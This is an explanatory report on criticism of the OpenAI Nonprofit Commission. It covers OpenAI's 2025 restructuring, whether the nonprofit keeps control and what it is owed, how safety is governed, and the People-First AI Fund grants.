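# Criticism of the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission: grantmaking, nonprofit control and safety

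## What was the OpenAI Nonprofit Commission, and why did it meet with suspicion?

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission was a temporary group that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, set up in April 2025 to advise its nonprofit's board on philanthropy. Four advisors and a convener, most of them prominent in Californian public life, gathered ideas from charities and community groups and published a report in July 2025. OpenAI was then trying to end the nonprofit's control over its business, and two state attorneys general had the power to block the change. Former employees, a coalition of Californian nonprofits, law scholars and writers on AI safety saw the commission as a distraction. They said it would discuss grants while the open questions were who would control OpenAI, what the charity was owed and who would govern safety.

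### How a charity came to control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab, incorporated in Delaware and run from San Francisco. OpenAI (2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, one of the founders. The articles of incorporation, as amended in 2020, give the charitable purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and rule out "the private gain of any person". The campaign group Not for Private Gain (2025) quotes both phrases in an open letter. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is OpenAI's name for highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Building AGI is therefore a means to the charitable purpose, which is that AGI should go well for everyone, whoever builds it. Much of the later criticism relies on this distinction.

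Donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. In 2019 it estimated that it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion, and it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) put the cap at as much as 100 times the money invested. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, only a minority of its directors could hold a financial stake, and investors signed agreements that put the mission ahead of their returns.

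On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no vote on the dismissal. It and Thrive Capital, the second-largest shareholder, helped organize the effort to reinstate him, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Investors Try to Get Sam Altman Back as CEO*. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees also backed Altman, and within a week he was chief executive again. Most of the directors who had removed him left.

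Fortune (2023) reported at the time that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, planned to push for changes to the board's structure. *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* (Obsolete, April 2025) reports that other investors went further and began to demand an end to the nonprofit arrangement. OpenAI gave a blander reason in December 2024, writing that investors at this scale "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares without a cap. These explanations could both be true, but wanting ordinary shares is very different from wanting to get rid of the board that had fired Altman, and only press reports support the claim that investors wanted the latter.

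### The December 2024 plan and the regulators

Reuters broke the news in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control, in *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say* (2024). OpenAI published its plan on 27 December. The company would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit. This corporation, rather than the nonprofit, would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisors, and would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI said the plan would make it one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

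A good deal of OpenAI's funding depended on its restructuring. The company had to restructure by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese group SoftBank. Obsolete, relying on earlier press reports, put the amount at risk at $20 billion. Investors in a $6.6 billion round in October 2024 could ask for their money back, with ten percent interest, if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025), a letter to California dated 15 May, the company's lawyers conceded that its recent investments were "conditioned on near-term structure changes".

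To finish, OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. A charity has no shareholders who can sue directors who breach their duties, so American states rely on the attorney general, who acts for the public and can investigate a charity's transactions and go to court to stop them. Fortune explained in April 2025 that OpenAI fell under both offices because California supervises charities that operate there and the nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware.

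California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI's conversion. On 6 December 2024, three weeks before OpenAI published its plan, one of his deputies wrote to ask how the company intended to move assets out of a nonprofit whose property was "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose". Johnson revealed the letter in January in *California Is Investigating OpenAI's Conversion To A For-Profit Company*. Bonta's office also had a precedent. When the insurer Blue Cross of California moved most of its managed-care business into a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s, state regulators pressed it into endowing two new foundations with more than $3 billion. One of them was The California Endowment, which later supplied two of the commission's five members.

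### What OpenAI asked the commission to do

On 2 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that its board had directed the company to convene a group of experts. The group would "help OpenAI's philanthropy understand the most urgent and intractable problems nonprofits face" and gather views from people in health, science, education and public services, particularly in California. The experts had 90 days, and the board committed to "consider" what they submitted as it reshaped the nonprofit "well before the end of 2025".

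OpenAI (2025) then named the advisors on 15 April and described their work. They were to advise the board on a transparent process for consulting communities, bring together what those communities said, and submit findings, keeping in mind "both the promise and risks of AI". OpenAI did not ask for their view on the restructuring in either announcement.

Daniel Zingale, the convener, had advised three California governors, including Arnold Schwarzenegger and Gavin Newsom. He had also run the state's Department of Managed Health Care and been a senior vice president of The California Endowment. Robert Ross, who trained in medicine, had led that foundation for more than two decades. Dolores Huerta, who had just turned 95, co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962 and later started a foundation that trains community organizers. Monica Lozano had published and edited *La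 Opinión*, the country's largest Spanish-language newspaper, and had headed a foundation that helps low-income Californians get to college. She also sat on Apple's board. Jack Oliver, who fits the pattern least well, is a lawyer, investor and longtime Republican fundraiser who once co-chaired the ONE Campaign against poverty and disease.

The five members were a strong group to advise on grants in California, but, as Obsolete pointed out, none had clear experience in AI governance. They also came from the same small circle as OpenAI's opponents. The current heads of The California Endowment and of the Weingart Foundation, which Lozano had once chaired, had both signed the coalition's January letter to Bonta. OpenAI may have wanted people whom Californian charities already trusted, or it may have hoped to win over some of the coalition's friends.

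OpenAI said the commission would help it do philanthropy well. The board wanted to hear from "those closest to the work", and board member Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, said the commission would ground OpenAI's giving in real-world insight. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that AI tools would free charities' money from overhead and staffing (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*). Zingale spoke of putting AI "in the hands of everyday people" in an interview for *OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*, an Associated Press story published by AM 590 The Answer. The reporter also noted that Huerta's advice would not be binding.

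### The critics

The largest group is the coalition now known as EyesOnOpenAI, more than 50 mostly Californian nonprofits, foundations and labor groups led by the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity. Another group, Not For Private Gain, brings together former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Joseph Stiglitz. In an April 2025 letter, it asked both attorneys general to preserve nonprofit control. Twelve former employees, five of whom also signed that letter, tried to file a court brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*), but the judge later declined to admit it. Rose Chan Loui and Michael Dorff, who study nonprofits and corporate law at UCLA, criticized the plan in the press. The consumer group Public Citizen had been objecting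 the longest, and had written its *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta* before the coalition wrote its first.

These people wanted different things. Fred Blackwell, who heads the San Francisco Foundation, had no objection to a conversion as such. "We really just want to make sure that the assets are properly accounted for," he said in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*, adding that the process should result in an independent entity. Not For Private Gain argued that no price could make up for the loss of nonprofit control.

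Critics objected that the commission's task did not include the question of whether the nonprofit would keep control of the company. The former employees saw that control as the safeguard that made OpenAI's work on AGI acceptable. Critics also wanted a proper valuation of what the nonprofit stood to give up, and feared that talk of generous grants would replace it. They doubted that advisors whom OpenAI had picked, and who reported to its board, could speak for the public. Orson Aguilar, who runs LatinoProsperity, called the commission "a calculated distraction" in April 2025, three months before it delivered its report.

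### What the dates show

The charge of diversion rests partly on the calendar.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | California's attorney general asks OpenAI about its assets |
| 27 December 2024 | OpenAI publishes the December 2024 plan |
| 29 January 2025 | The coalition makes its first request to California |
| March 2025 | Coalition leaders meet OpenAI executives |
| 2 April 2025 | OpenAI announces the commission |
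| 9 April 2025 | The coalition files its petition |
| 11 April 2025 | Twelve former employees submit their court brief |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI names the advisors |
| 5 May 2025 | OpenAI announces the May 2025 plan |
| 17 July 2025 | The commission publishes its report |
| 18 July 2025 | OpenAI announces a $50 million fund |

OpenAI announced the commission a week before the petition, so the commission cannot have been a reply to it, but anyone at OpenAI who followed the matter would have expected a petition. In January the coalition had told Bonta that it would "soon be filing a formal administrative complaint". Its leaders had since met with OpenAI's executives, and California's inquiry was almost four months old.

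After the petition arrived, OpenAI cited the commission in its defence. A spokesman told the coalition the same day that OpenAI looked forward to getting advice from community leaders through the new commission, KQED reported. In the letter of 15 May, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it had created the commission to further its mission, "especially in the face of such detractors". This is the closest OpenAI came to admitting that it created the commission in response to critics, but the admission is partial, because the detractors in that passage are chiefly Musk and other commercial rivals. The lawyers added that the commission had invited all the petitioners to contribute ideas.

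The timing also has an innocent explanation. The December 2024 plan already had the nonprofit working in health care, education and science, a month before the coalition's first letter, and a board about to hand a charity billions of dollars would want advice on spending them. But the plan drew suspicion from the start. In December 2024, Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of AI policy, worried that a well-funded nonprofit would give the company leeway to turn into a "normal company", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). The dates show that OpenAI had a reason to want goodwill in California and knew it was under attack, but not which motive weighed more. The evidence supports roughly what Goldman concluded in April, that the commission "may be only partly about philanthropy".

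If the aim was to end discussion of who would control OpenAI, it failed within five weeks. On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced a revised plan. The company would still become a public benefit corporation, with ordinary shares and no cap on profits, but the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers told California that the nonprofit alone would appoint the company's directors and could remove them at any time. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* reported that the funding could go ahead on these terms, which suggests that ordinary shares were the investors' essential condition.

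OpenAI credited the change to civic leaders and to talks with the two attorneys general. The advisors had been in place for twenty days, and OpenAI gave them no part in the decision. But Altman wrote that he looked forward to working out the details with them, Microsoft and the regulators. He described their upcoming recommendations as ideas for the nonprofit's work in health, education, public services and scientific discovery.

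## Did the commission leave out who controls OpenAI and its safety?

The critics who made this charge in April 2025 had only OpenAI's announcements to judge by, and OpenAI still planned to end nonprofit control. In its 35-page report, published that July, the commission discussed governance more than the critics had reason to expect, but it said very little about the safety of OpenAI's models.

### The argument from purpose

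The argument starts from the nonprofit's legal purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity. A charity with that purpose could fund research or lobby for regulation, but controlling a company that may well build AGI is a stronger position, because the charity's board can decide how the company develops and releases the technology. OpenAI took this view itself in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, where it wrote that "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient" and that it had to work at the cutting edge. If control is the nonprofit's best means to its purpose, giving it up is the most important decision the board could make, and a group that advises only on philanthropy has to treat that decision as settled.

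According to the Not for Private Gain letter, OpenAI's existing structure required the directors to put the mission first even if the company never made a profit, and the attorneys general could enforce that duty. In a public benefit corporation, the letter said, only shareholders could sue the directors over how they balanced profit against the public benefit. The letter also raised the concern that the change could undermine OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

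Several people made versions of the argument to the journalist Garrison Lovely for his April 2025 article in Obsolete. Todor Markov, who had written a declaration supporting the former employees' court brief, said the fundamental question was whether the nonprofit would keep legal control, and wrote that the commission "does not address that question in any way". Michael Dorff commended OpenAI for looking for ways to use its technology for its mission, but did not see what this had to do with whether the nonprofit could abandon that mission. Rose Chan Loui thought the commission confirmed that OpenAI wanted "a typical corporate foundation", which could do a lot of good but would still depart from the original purpose.

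An anonymous former employee gave the best-known version, which supposes that in 1943 a charity holds a controlling interest in the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. The charity's mission is to make sure that nuclear technology benefits humanity, and the former employee asks how much money it should sell its interest for. The Not for Private Gain letter makes the same comparison. Money is useful to such a charity mainly for influencing how people build and use the technology, and the money from the sale could not buy back as much influence as the charity had sold.

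The analogy has two weak points. OpenAI was one of several companies at the frontier in 2025, so controlling it would not determine how AGI turned out. The analogy also assumes that control works, but Chan Loui has said that the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman exposed the structure's vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's own answer, in its letter to California of 15 May 2025, was that its structure had evolved so that it could pursue an unchanged mission against rivals "focused on private gain" (OpenAI, 2025). Control of a company gives a charity little power if that company has fallen behind. The Not for Private Gain signatories had already argued that keeping OpenAI ahead helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI gets to AGI first, and that the main reason to believe so was the nonprofit control that OpenAI wanted to remove. This is a good reply to the December 2024 plan,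 but it has less force against a plan that keeps nonprofit control and loosens only the financial terms.

### Why a charity cannot simply change its purpose

The critics also had a legal point. As Chan Loui explained in an essay for ProMarket in spring 2025, a charity's purpose is a binding commitment to the public. A board that wants to use existing assets for a different purpose needs a court's approval, and the attorney general takes part in the case. Under a doctrine called cy pres (roughly "as near as possible"), the court can approve a new purpose only if the old one has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new purpose must be close to the old one.

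Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz had examined those four grounds in February in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025). They found only impracticability worth arguing. OpenAI could argue that investors would not fund it under the existing constraints, but Chan Loui and Horwitz doubted that a court would accept this, because the nonprofit's purpose is to protect humanity rather than to win a race.

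As Chan Loui understood it, OpenAI's position was that only the nonprofit's activities would change, and that humanity would still benefit as the nonprofit spent its share of the profits on good works. She thought this plausible for a charity with a general purpose but not for one whose main activity was overseeing the development of AGI. The certificate of incorporation gives OpenAI a little more room than she allowed. The passages she quotes do not mention control of a company, and they let the nonprofit fund AI research and support related work on education, economics and safety policy. A foundation that gave up control and spent its money on making AI safe might have fitted those words, but the general giving in the December 2024 plan fits them badly.

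### Price or control

Critics who agreed that the commission missed the main issue disagreed about what that issue was. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition to Attorney General re OpenAI* (2025), the coalition asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, account for the full value of the charitable assets and move them to one or more independent nonprofits. Under these terms, OpenAI could separate from the charity as long as the charity received everything it was owed.

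The former employee told Lovely that fair market value was "just the wrong question", because it treated the restructuring as an ordinary corporate deal. Dorff could not think of any sum that would help the nonprofit pursue its mission better than control did, and Chan Loui called the nonprofit's position "priceless". The Not for Private Gain signatories cited a 2002 Pennsylvania case in which the state's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the chocolate maker Hershey. The court found that even a premium for control would be inadequate. The case does not bind judges in California or Delaware, but it shows that a court can refuse to put a price on control.

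In their February article, Chan Loui and Horwitz took a middle position. They accepted that the nonprofit might give up control if it received fair value, including compensation for the loss of control, and had a board on which most members had no economic interest in OpenAI or its partners. They said its new work should include monitoring OpenAI and other AI companies and reporting on their conduct. A commission on philanthropy could have been useful here if OpenAI had asked it how a nonprofit might do that job.

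In May 2025, while the commission was still working, OpenAI promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, and the dispute moved to what control meant. Not For Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI had to provide more detail. Chan Loui, interviewed on 6 May for 80,000 Hours' *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, said, "The words are great, but what's going to back that up?" Before the plan, the nonprofit could give the business direct instructions. Now it would be one shareholder among several, with whatever special rights OpenAI wrote into the new documents. Chan Loui did not object to grants as long as they were in addition to the safety purpose. The commission still had ten weeks to consider what powers the nonprofit would need.

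### Whom the commission heard

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit (2025) heard from more than 500 people and 100 organizations over three months. It says the organizations represent more than 7 million Americans. It requested input, held seven community listening sessions and talked with OpenAI's senior AI researchers. It did not publish its questions or a tally of the answers, so readers can't tell how often people brought up control or safety.

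Most of the organizations in the appendix to the commission's report are community groups, charities and unions. Some, such as the Dolores Huerta Foundation and The California Endowment, have ties to commission members. But the appendix also lists the San Francisco Foundation and LatinoProsperity, which led the coalition, and Encode AI and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, whose staff were among the main drafters of the Not for Private Gain letter. It also includes two groups that work on the dangers of advanced AI, the Alignment Research Center and the AI Futures Project.

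As critics complained, none of the advisors had evident experience in AI governance. This mattered because people who do not know the field are less likely to ask who can stop a dangerous model. But the commission had access to people who did know the field, including OpenAI's sharpest opponents, so ignorance is not a very convincing explanation for what it left out.

### What it recommended on control

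The commission devoted a one-page section to governance. It wrote that AI is "too consequential to be governed solely by the private sector". It called the nonprofit's accountability to the attorneys general of California and Delaware a source of credibility, and wanted their oversight to continue after the restructuring. It asked for guaranteed funding, strict conflict-of-interest rules, board members whose highest loyalty is to the public mission, and regular public reports on progress toward it. Recommendation 3 repeats most of this and adds that changes to the structure should come in phases.

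The ten recommendations divide as follows.

| No. | Recommendation | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adopt a binding mission and values charter | Governance |
| 2 | Align investment and ownership with the mission | Part governance, part funding |
| 3 | Ensure independence and legal accountability | Governance |
| 4 | Invest in "the systems of everyday life" | Funding |
| 5 | Launch an emergency fund for civic groups | Funding |
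| 6 | Teach the public to understand and influence AI | Civic programs |
| 7 | Reform how philanthropy works | Funding |
| 8 | Run the nonprofit as a "civic platform" | Funding and civic programs |
| 9 | Keep money and staff ready for rapid response | Funding |
| 10 | Build in community feedback and dissent | Governance |

Three of the ten are about governance, six are about funding and civic programs, and one is mixed because it calls for fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets. The classification of number 7 is arguable, because it would also set term limits for grantmaking staff and require that a human lead the nonprofit. Number 10 is about how communities would guide the nonprofit. Only number 3 and parts of numbers 1 and 2 deal with how the nonprofit would restrain the company.

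The Associated Press nonetheless treated nonprofit control as the main message. Its story, which Newsday carried, opened with the statement that OpenAI "should continue to be controlled by a nonprofit". Zingale, the convener, encouraged this reading by telling the reporter that AI was too important to entrust to any one sector, private or governmental, and that the nonprofit model made room for a "common sector" in which the public could take part.

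The commission was less explicit about the nonprofit's control of OpenAI than the Associated Press was. It referred throughout to the nonprofit that "oversees" OpenAI, and its remarks about the private sector make most sense if that oversight continues. But it did not write that the nonprofit must keep control, or that it should choose the company's directors or be able to overrule them. Much of what the commission asked for, including an independent board, guaranteed money and "insulation from for-profit interference", would protect the charity from the company, whereas the critics wanted the charity to have power over the company. A well-funded, independent foundation with shares in the company but no control over it, much like the one in the December 2024 plan, could have met most of the commission's demands.

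In a few places, the commission did go well beyond philanthropy and address the company's business. Its proposed charter would cover the design of OpenAI's platforms as well as the nonprofit's grants. The commission also set out principles for any social media or creator tools OpenAI might build, including that they should counter disinformation and protect the right to dissent, but it did not explain who would enforce them.

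### What it recommended on safety

Safety is the seventh of ten "strategic priorities" in the body of the report. The commission wrote that safety should be "a structural mandate" and that AI systems pose profound risks to individuals, institutions and democracy. It wanted the nonprofit to resist commercial pressure to play down harm, to fund independent safety research, and to support adversarial testing, or red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system misbehave. As an example, it suggested that civil society groups run red-teaming centers with ethicists, unions and human rights organizations.

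These proposals are sensible, and some AI safety researchers would welcome the money, but none of the commission's ten recommendations is about safety. Recommendation 4 is that the nonprofit invest in line with the strategic priorities. It lists seven themes, including local organizing, worker power and public literacy, but not safety. At the end of the report, the commission proposed a public report card on OpenAI and its competitors, to be drawn up a year later, but none of the five suggested measures is whether their models are safe.

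The commission illustrated its safety priority with a quotation about companies scraping people's stories and selling them back. It used the word "misalignment", the usual term for AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, only when it wrote that the risk "goes beyond" it, toward more extraction, disparity and disconnection. It did not discuss catastrophic risk by name. Yet OpenAI itself has warned that a misaligned superintelligent AGI "could cause grievous harm to the world", and such warnings are a large part of why the critics cared about control.

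The commission also did not discuss who may stop the release of a dangerous model. It did not mention the Safety and Security Committee, the part of the nonprofit's board that oversees the safety of OpenAI's models. It quoted the Charter repeatedly but left out the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. The critics' April 2025 prediction was therefore largely right about safety. It was about half right about control, because the commission defended the nonprofit's public role without naming the powers that role requires.

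### The replies

The simplest defence of the commission is that OpenAI asked it for advice on philanthropy, so it can hardly be blamed for not discussing control and safety. But the critics' complaint was that OpenAI had not asked about control and safety, and anyone making this defence concedes that. OpenAI's board quoted the philanthropic mandate in a statement on 17 July, when the report came out. It called the findings independent and "valuable input" but committed to none of them (OpenAI, 2025). The commission understood its task more broadly than the board did. It wrote that OpenAI had asked it to help shape "the next evolution of its nonprofit", and on that reading it was free to discuss who can halt a release.

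Zingale defended the commission as independent. He told the Associated Press that the members had decided early on not to deal with Altman at all, and the commission wrote that it had initiated every meeting. Nothing suggests that OpenAI dictated the text. Zingale also said that the people they met wanted to know "where are the important choices being made and who's making them". The report does not answer that question for the most consequential choice, whether to release a powerful model.

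By July OpenAI had already promised that the nonprofit would stay in control, so the commission may have seen no need to argue for it. But the promise was still vague. The Associated Press noted that OpenAI had not said how large the nonprofit's shareholding would be. The commission could have set out what the nonprofit needed to make its control real.

Critics seem to have published little or nothing about the finished report, but they kept asking about control. On 4 August 2025, the people who led the Not for Private Gain letter, EyesOnOpenAI and the watchdog group The Midas Project released an open letter with more than 100 signatories and seven questions for OpenAI. They asked whether the restructuring would disempower the nonprofit and what the nonprofit's operating agreement with the company contained. By then, the critics who wanted a fair price and those who wanted control were asking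 the same questions. Encode (2025) announced the letter without mentioning the commission.

Chan Loui's prediction of a corporate foundation came up again in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. A lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), Taylor replied that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". By then the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release, a power ordinary foundations don't have.

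## Did community grants draw attention from what the charity was owed?

In April 2025, the leaders of EyesOnOpenAI feared that the nonprofit would become the grantmaker Taylor later described. They believed that OpenAI owed the charity far more than it would ever give to community groups, and that talk of grants would distract from how much it owed.

### The charge of pandering

Orson Aguilar made the complaint twice that month to Obsolete. Before OpenAI named the advisors, he said the commission was a reaction to the coalition's campaign and a distraction from whether the nonprofit was truly independent and what its assets were really worth. Afterwards he called it "a calculated PR stunt to distract us from the real issue", by which he meant the movement of charitable assets into private hands. The commission also reminded him of 2008, when the banks that had helped crash the economy decided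 that other people needed lessons in financial literacy. Such lessons may be useful, but they draw attention away from what the banks did.

The anonymous former employee who made the Manhattan Project comparison was harsher, saying that most charities don't care about AI safety and that presumably neither California's attorney general nor the people he listens to know much about it. The former employee said OpenAI was "pandering" by promising a rich science and education nonprofit and singling out California, and that this felt "like a bribe" to the state's nonprofit sector, the group most likely to object. The former employee was happy for OpenAI to give billions to Californian schools and laboratories, but not for it to treat the gifts as a way out of its mission.

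OpenAI did single out California, where an official could block its plans, and it chose advisors whom Californian charities knew. The motive is an inference, because neither Aguilar nor the former employee offered direct evidence of what OpenAI's executives intended.

The grants that followed only partly fit the idea of a bribe to California. They went to groups across the United States, and one recipient that belongs to the coalition reported no unusual limits on its advocacy. But OpenAI promised the money in July 2025 and opened the fund in September, while the attorneys general were still deciding. Nearly 3,000 organizations applied, which gave them a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI when their objections would have mattered most.

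### The health-insurer precedent

The coalition's model for what should have happened is the 1990s conversion of California's nonprofit health insurers, including Blue Cross. Judith Bell, the chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, set out the lesson in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). The state let the insurers convert only after they had permanently set aside their charitable assets for the public. The deals produced The California Endowment, the California Wellness Foundation and the California Health Care Foundation, all with boards separate from the companies that had generated their wealth. Bell concludes that a nonprofit's assets belong to the public rather than to its founders or executives, and that people independent of the company must govern them.

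As the former head of The California Endowment, Robert Ross knew well what a conversion could give the public, but the commission did not discuss the insurers in its report.

The same principles underlie the coalition's 2025 request that Bonta move OpenAI's charitable assets to an independent nonprofit. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the new nonprofit's board would be chosen through an open process and would have authority to monitor OpenAI's business.

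The precedent fits the December 2024 plan well, because that plan would have separated the charity from the business much as the insurers' deals did. It fits the outcome less well, because OpenAI's nonprofit kept control of the company, whereas the insurers' foundations did not go on running the insurers. A charity that controls a company cannot make a clean break from it, but it can have its own directors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy compares OpenAI's nonprofit with Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls drug companies but, as critics point out, has a fully independent board and a record of large, predictable grants. Bell's complaint that OpenAI's nonprofit and company are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles" is therefore strongest as an objection to their overlapping boards.

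The two cases also differ in purpose. A health foundation can continue much of a nonprofit insurer's work by paying for care. Critics who think no amount of money could replace control of OpenAI say grants could not continue its work in this way.

### Why the stake is hard to value

Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had three things of value: control of the company, a capped stake, and a right to whatever profits remained after investors reached their caps. It received the stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the new business. OpenAI's lawyers told California that the stake was fair value according to an independent valuation.

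None of these had a market price. The nearest thing to an outside offer was Elon Musk's bid of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, about 62 percent of the $157 billion at which investors had valued OpenAI the previous October. His bid is poor evidence of what a neutral buyer would have paid, because he ran a competitor and was suing OpenAI, and Obsolete said he probably wanted to derail the conversion or make it more expensive.

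The nonprofit's claim on leftover profits is the hardest part to value. Under the highest cap, an investor who put in $1 billion could collect $100 billion before the nonprofit received any profit from that investment. The claim would therefore bring in little even if OpenAI became a very large company, but a vast amount if it became the most valuable company in history.

In October 2025 Obsolete used the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth to calculate a value of $30.9 trillion for OpenAI. Under the old caps on investors' returns, the overwhelming majority of that would have gone to the nonprofit, while a 26 percent shareholding would be worth about $8 trillion. If OpenAI instead stayed near $500 billion, many investors might never reach their caps, and 26 percent of the ordinary shares could well be worth more than the nonprofit's old claim. Whether the exchange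 was fair depends on how likely the extreme outcome was, and experts disagree widely about that.

In May 2025, Altman defended removing the caps, writing that they had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI but not in a world with many strong competitors. "This is not a sale", he added. OpenAI had made the same point in April, when it said that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere", Roth reported in *OpenAI names new nonprofit 'advisors'*. Altman was right that the nonprofit was not selling the company and leaving, but it was exchanging one set of financial rights for another, and a charity needs a fair price for that too.

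If he is right that no company will dominate, investors are unlikely to reach their caps and would gain little from removing them. Obsolete concluded that investors who pressed for the change must have seen a real chance of reaching the caps. That is plausible but not certain, since they also wanted ordinary shares they could sell after a stock market listing.

### How the nonprofit came to own 26 percent

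In September 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit's stake would exceed $100 billion. In October it gave the final figure of about 26 percent, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft got about 27 percent, while employees and other investors together held around 47 percent, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The nonprofit also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI did not say how many shares the warrant would bring.

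OpenAI does not appear to have published a valuation from the independent financial advisors it had promised, so outsiders cannot tell how much weight, if any, the calculation gave to control or to profits above the caps.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attempted the missing calculation in October 2025. He argued that control alone should entitle the nonprofit to 20 to 40 percent of the company, and that a fair deal would have left it with more than half the shares. His figure for control is probably too high, because the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. His complaint about the caps does not depend on that figure, since the nonprofit gave up its claim to the leftover profits whether or not it kept control.

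The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission (2025) had raised the subject three months earlier. In its second recommendation, it asked for "fair valuation of assets transferred to or governed by the nonprofit" and for transparent accounting, especially because OpenAI had derived the value from people's collective data, labor and culture. This is close to what the coalition wanted, and it counts against the view that the advisors were helping OpenAI draw attention away from the issue. But the commission did not name a method, a figure or an independent valuer, and OpenAI's board did not mention valuation in its reply to the report.

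Bret Taylor gave OpenAI's main defence when the restructuring closed in October 2025. He wrote that the more the company succeeds, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth", and the more the nonprofit will have for philanthropy. So far he has been right about the stake's value. But the stake also exposes the charity to a fall in one company's value, and by January 2026 the coalition was planning to press the charity to diversify. The stake also gives the charity a large financial interest in the growth of a company it is supposed to restrain.

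The coalition raised the issue of valuation again in May 2026, during the trial of Musk's lawsuit. In a letter announced in Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), it asked Bonta to have an independent third party value the nonprofit's assets and to make sure the nonprofit got what it was owed before OpenAI sold shares to the public. It cited the trial record as evidence of a lack of accounting and of leaders who put investors first. It also asked him to check whether the nonprofit's governance protected those assets from conflicts of interest.

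A stock market listing would give the nonprofit's shares a market price, but it would not show what the rights it gave up in 2025 had been worth. The split would also be harder to correct once public investors had bought shares.

The coalition has not settled on a figure of its own. In 2025 it spoke of up to $300 billion in charitable assets. That was the value of the entire company at the time, so it left nothing for investors. In May 2026 it put the assets at $180 billion or more. Its case for an independent valuation doesn't depend on either number being right.

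### The People-First AI Fund

OpenAI responded much faster to the commission's request for an emergency fund. The day after the report came out in July 2025, the company announced an initial $50 million in *A $50 million fund to build with communities*, saying it was "answering the call from the Commission". The commission had requested the fund as a stopgap for civic groups that were losing other donors, and had warned that it was "not a substitute for the structural transformation" the commission wanted.

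The money became the People-First AI Fund, and in December 2025 the nonprofit awarded $40.5 million of it to 208 groups, an average of about $195,000. Recipients could spend the grants as they liked. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025), the fund was open to nonprofits with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million. Outside advisers reviewed the applications and the board made the final choice. Few of the recipients specialize in technology. They include journalism organizations, dance companies and a youth orchestra in Pittsburgh. The orchestra received $90,000, a tenth of its annual budget, and proposed to look into an app that would bookmark a conductor's comments in rehearsal recordings.

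The OpenAI Foundation awarded the remaining $9.5 million in 2026, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Most of it went to health organizations, such as Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs, and Dollar For, which helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. The Lenfest Institute for Journalism also received a grant to train local reporters to use AI. The nonprofit then committed another $50 million for 2026 to community services, the arts and local media.

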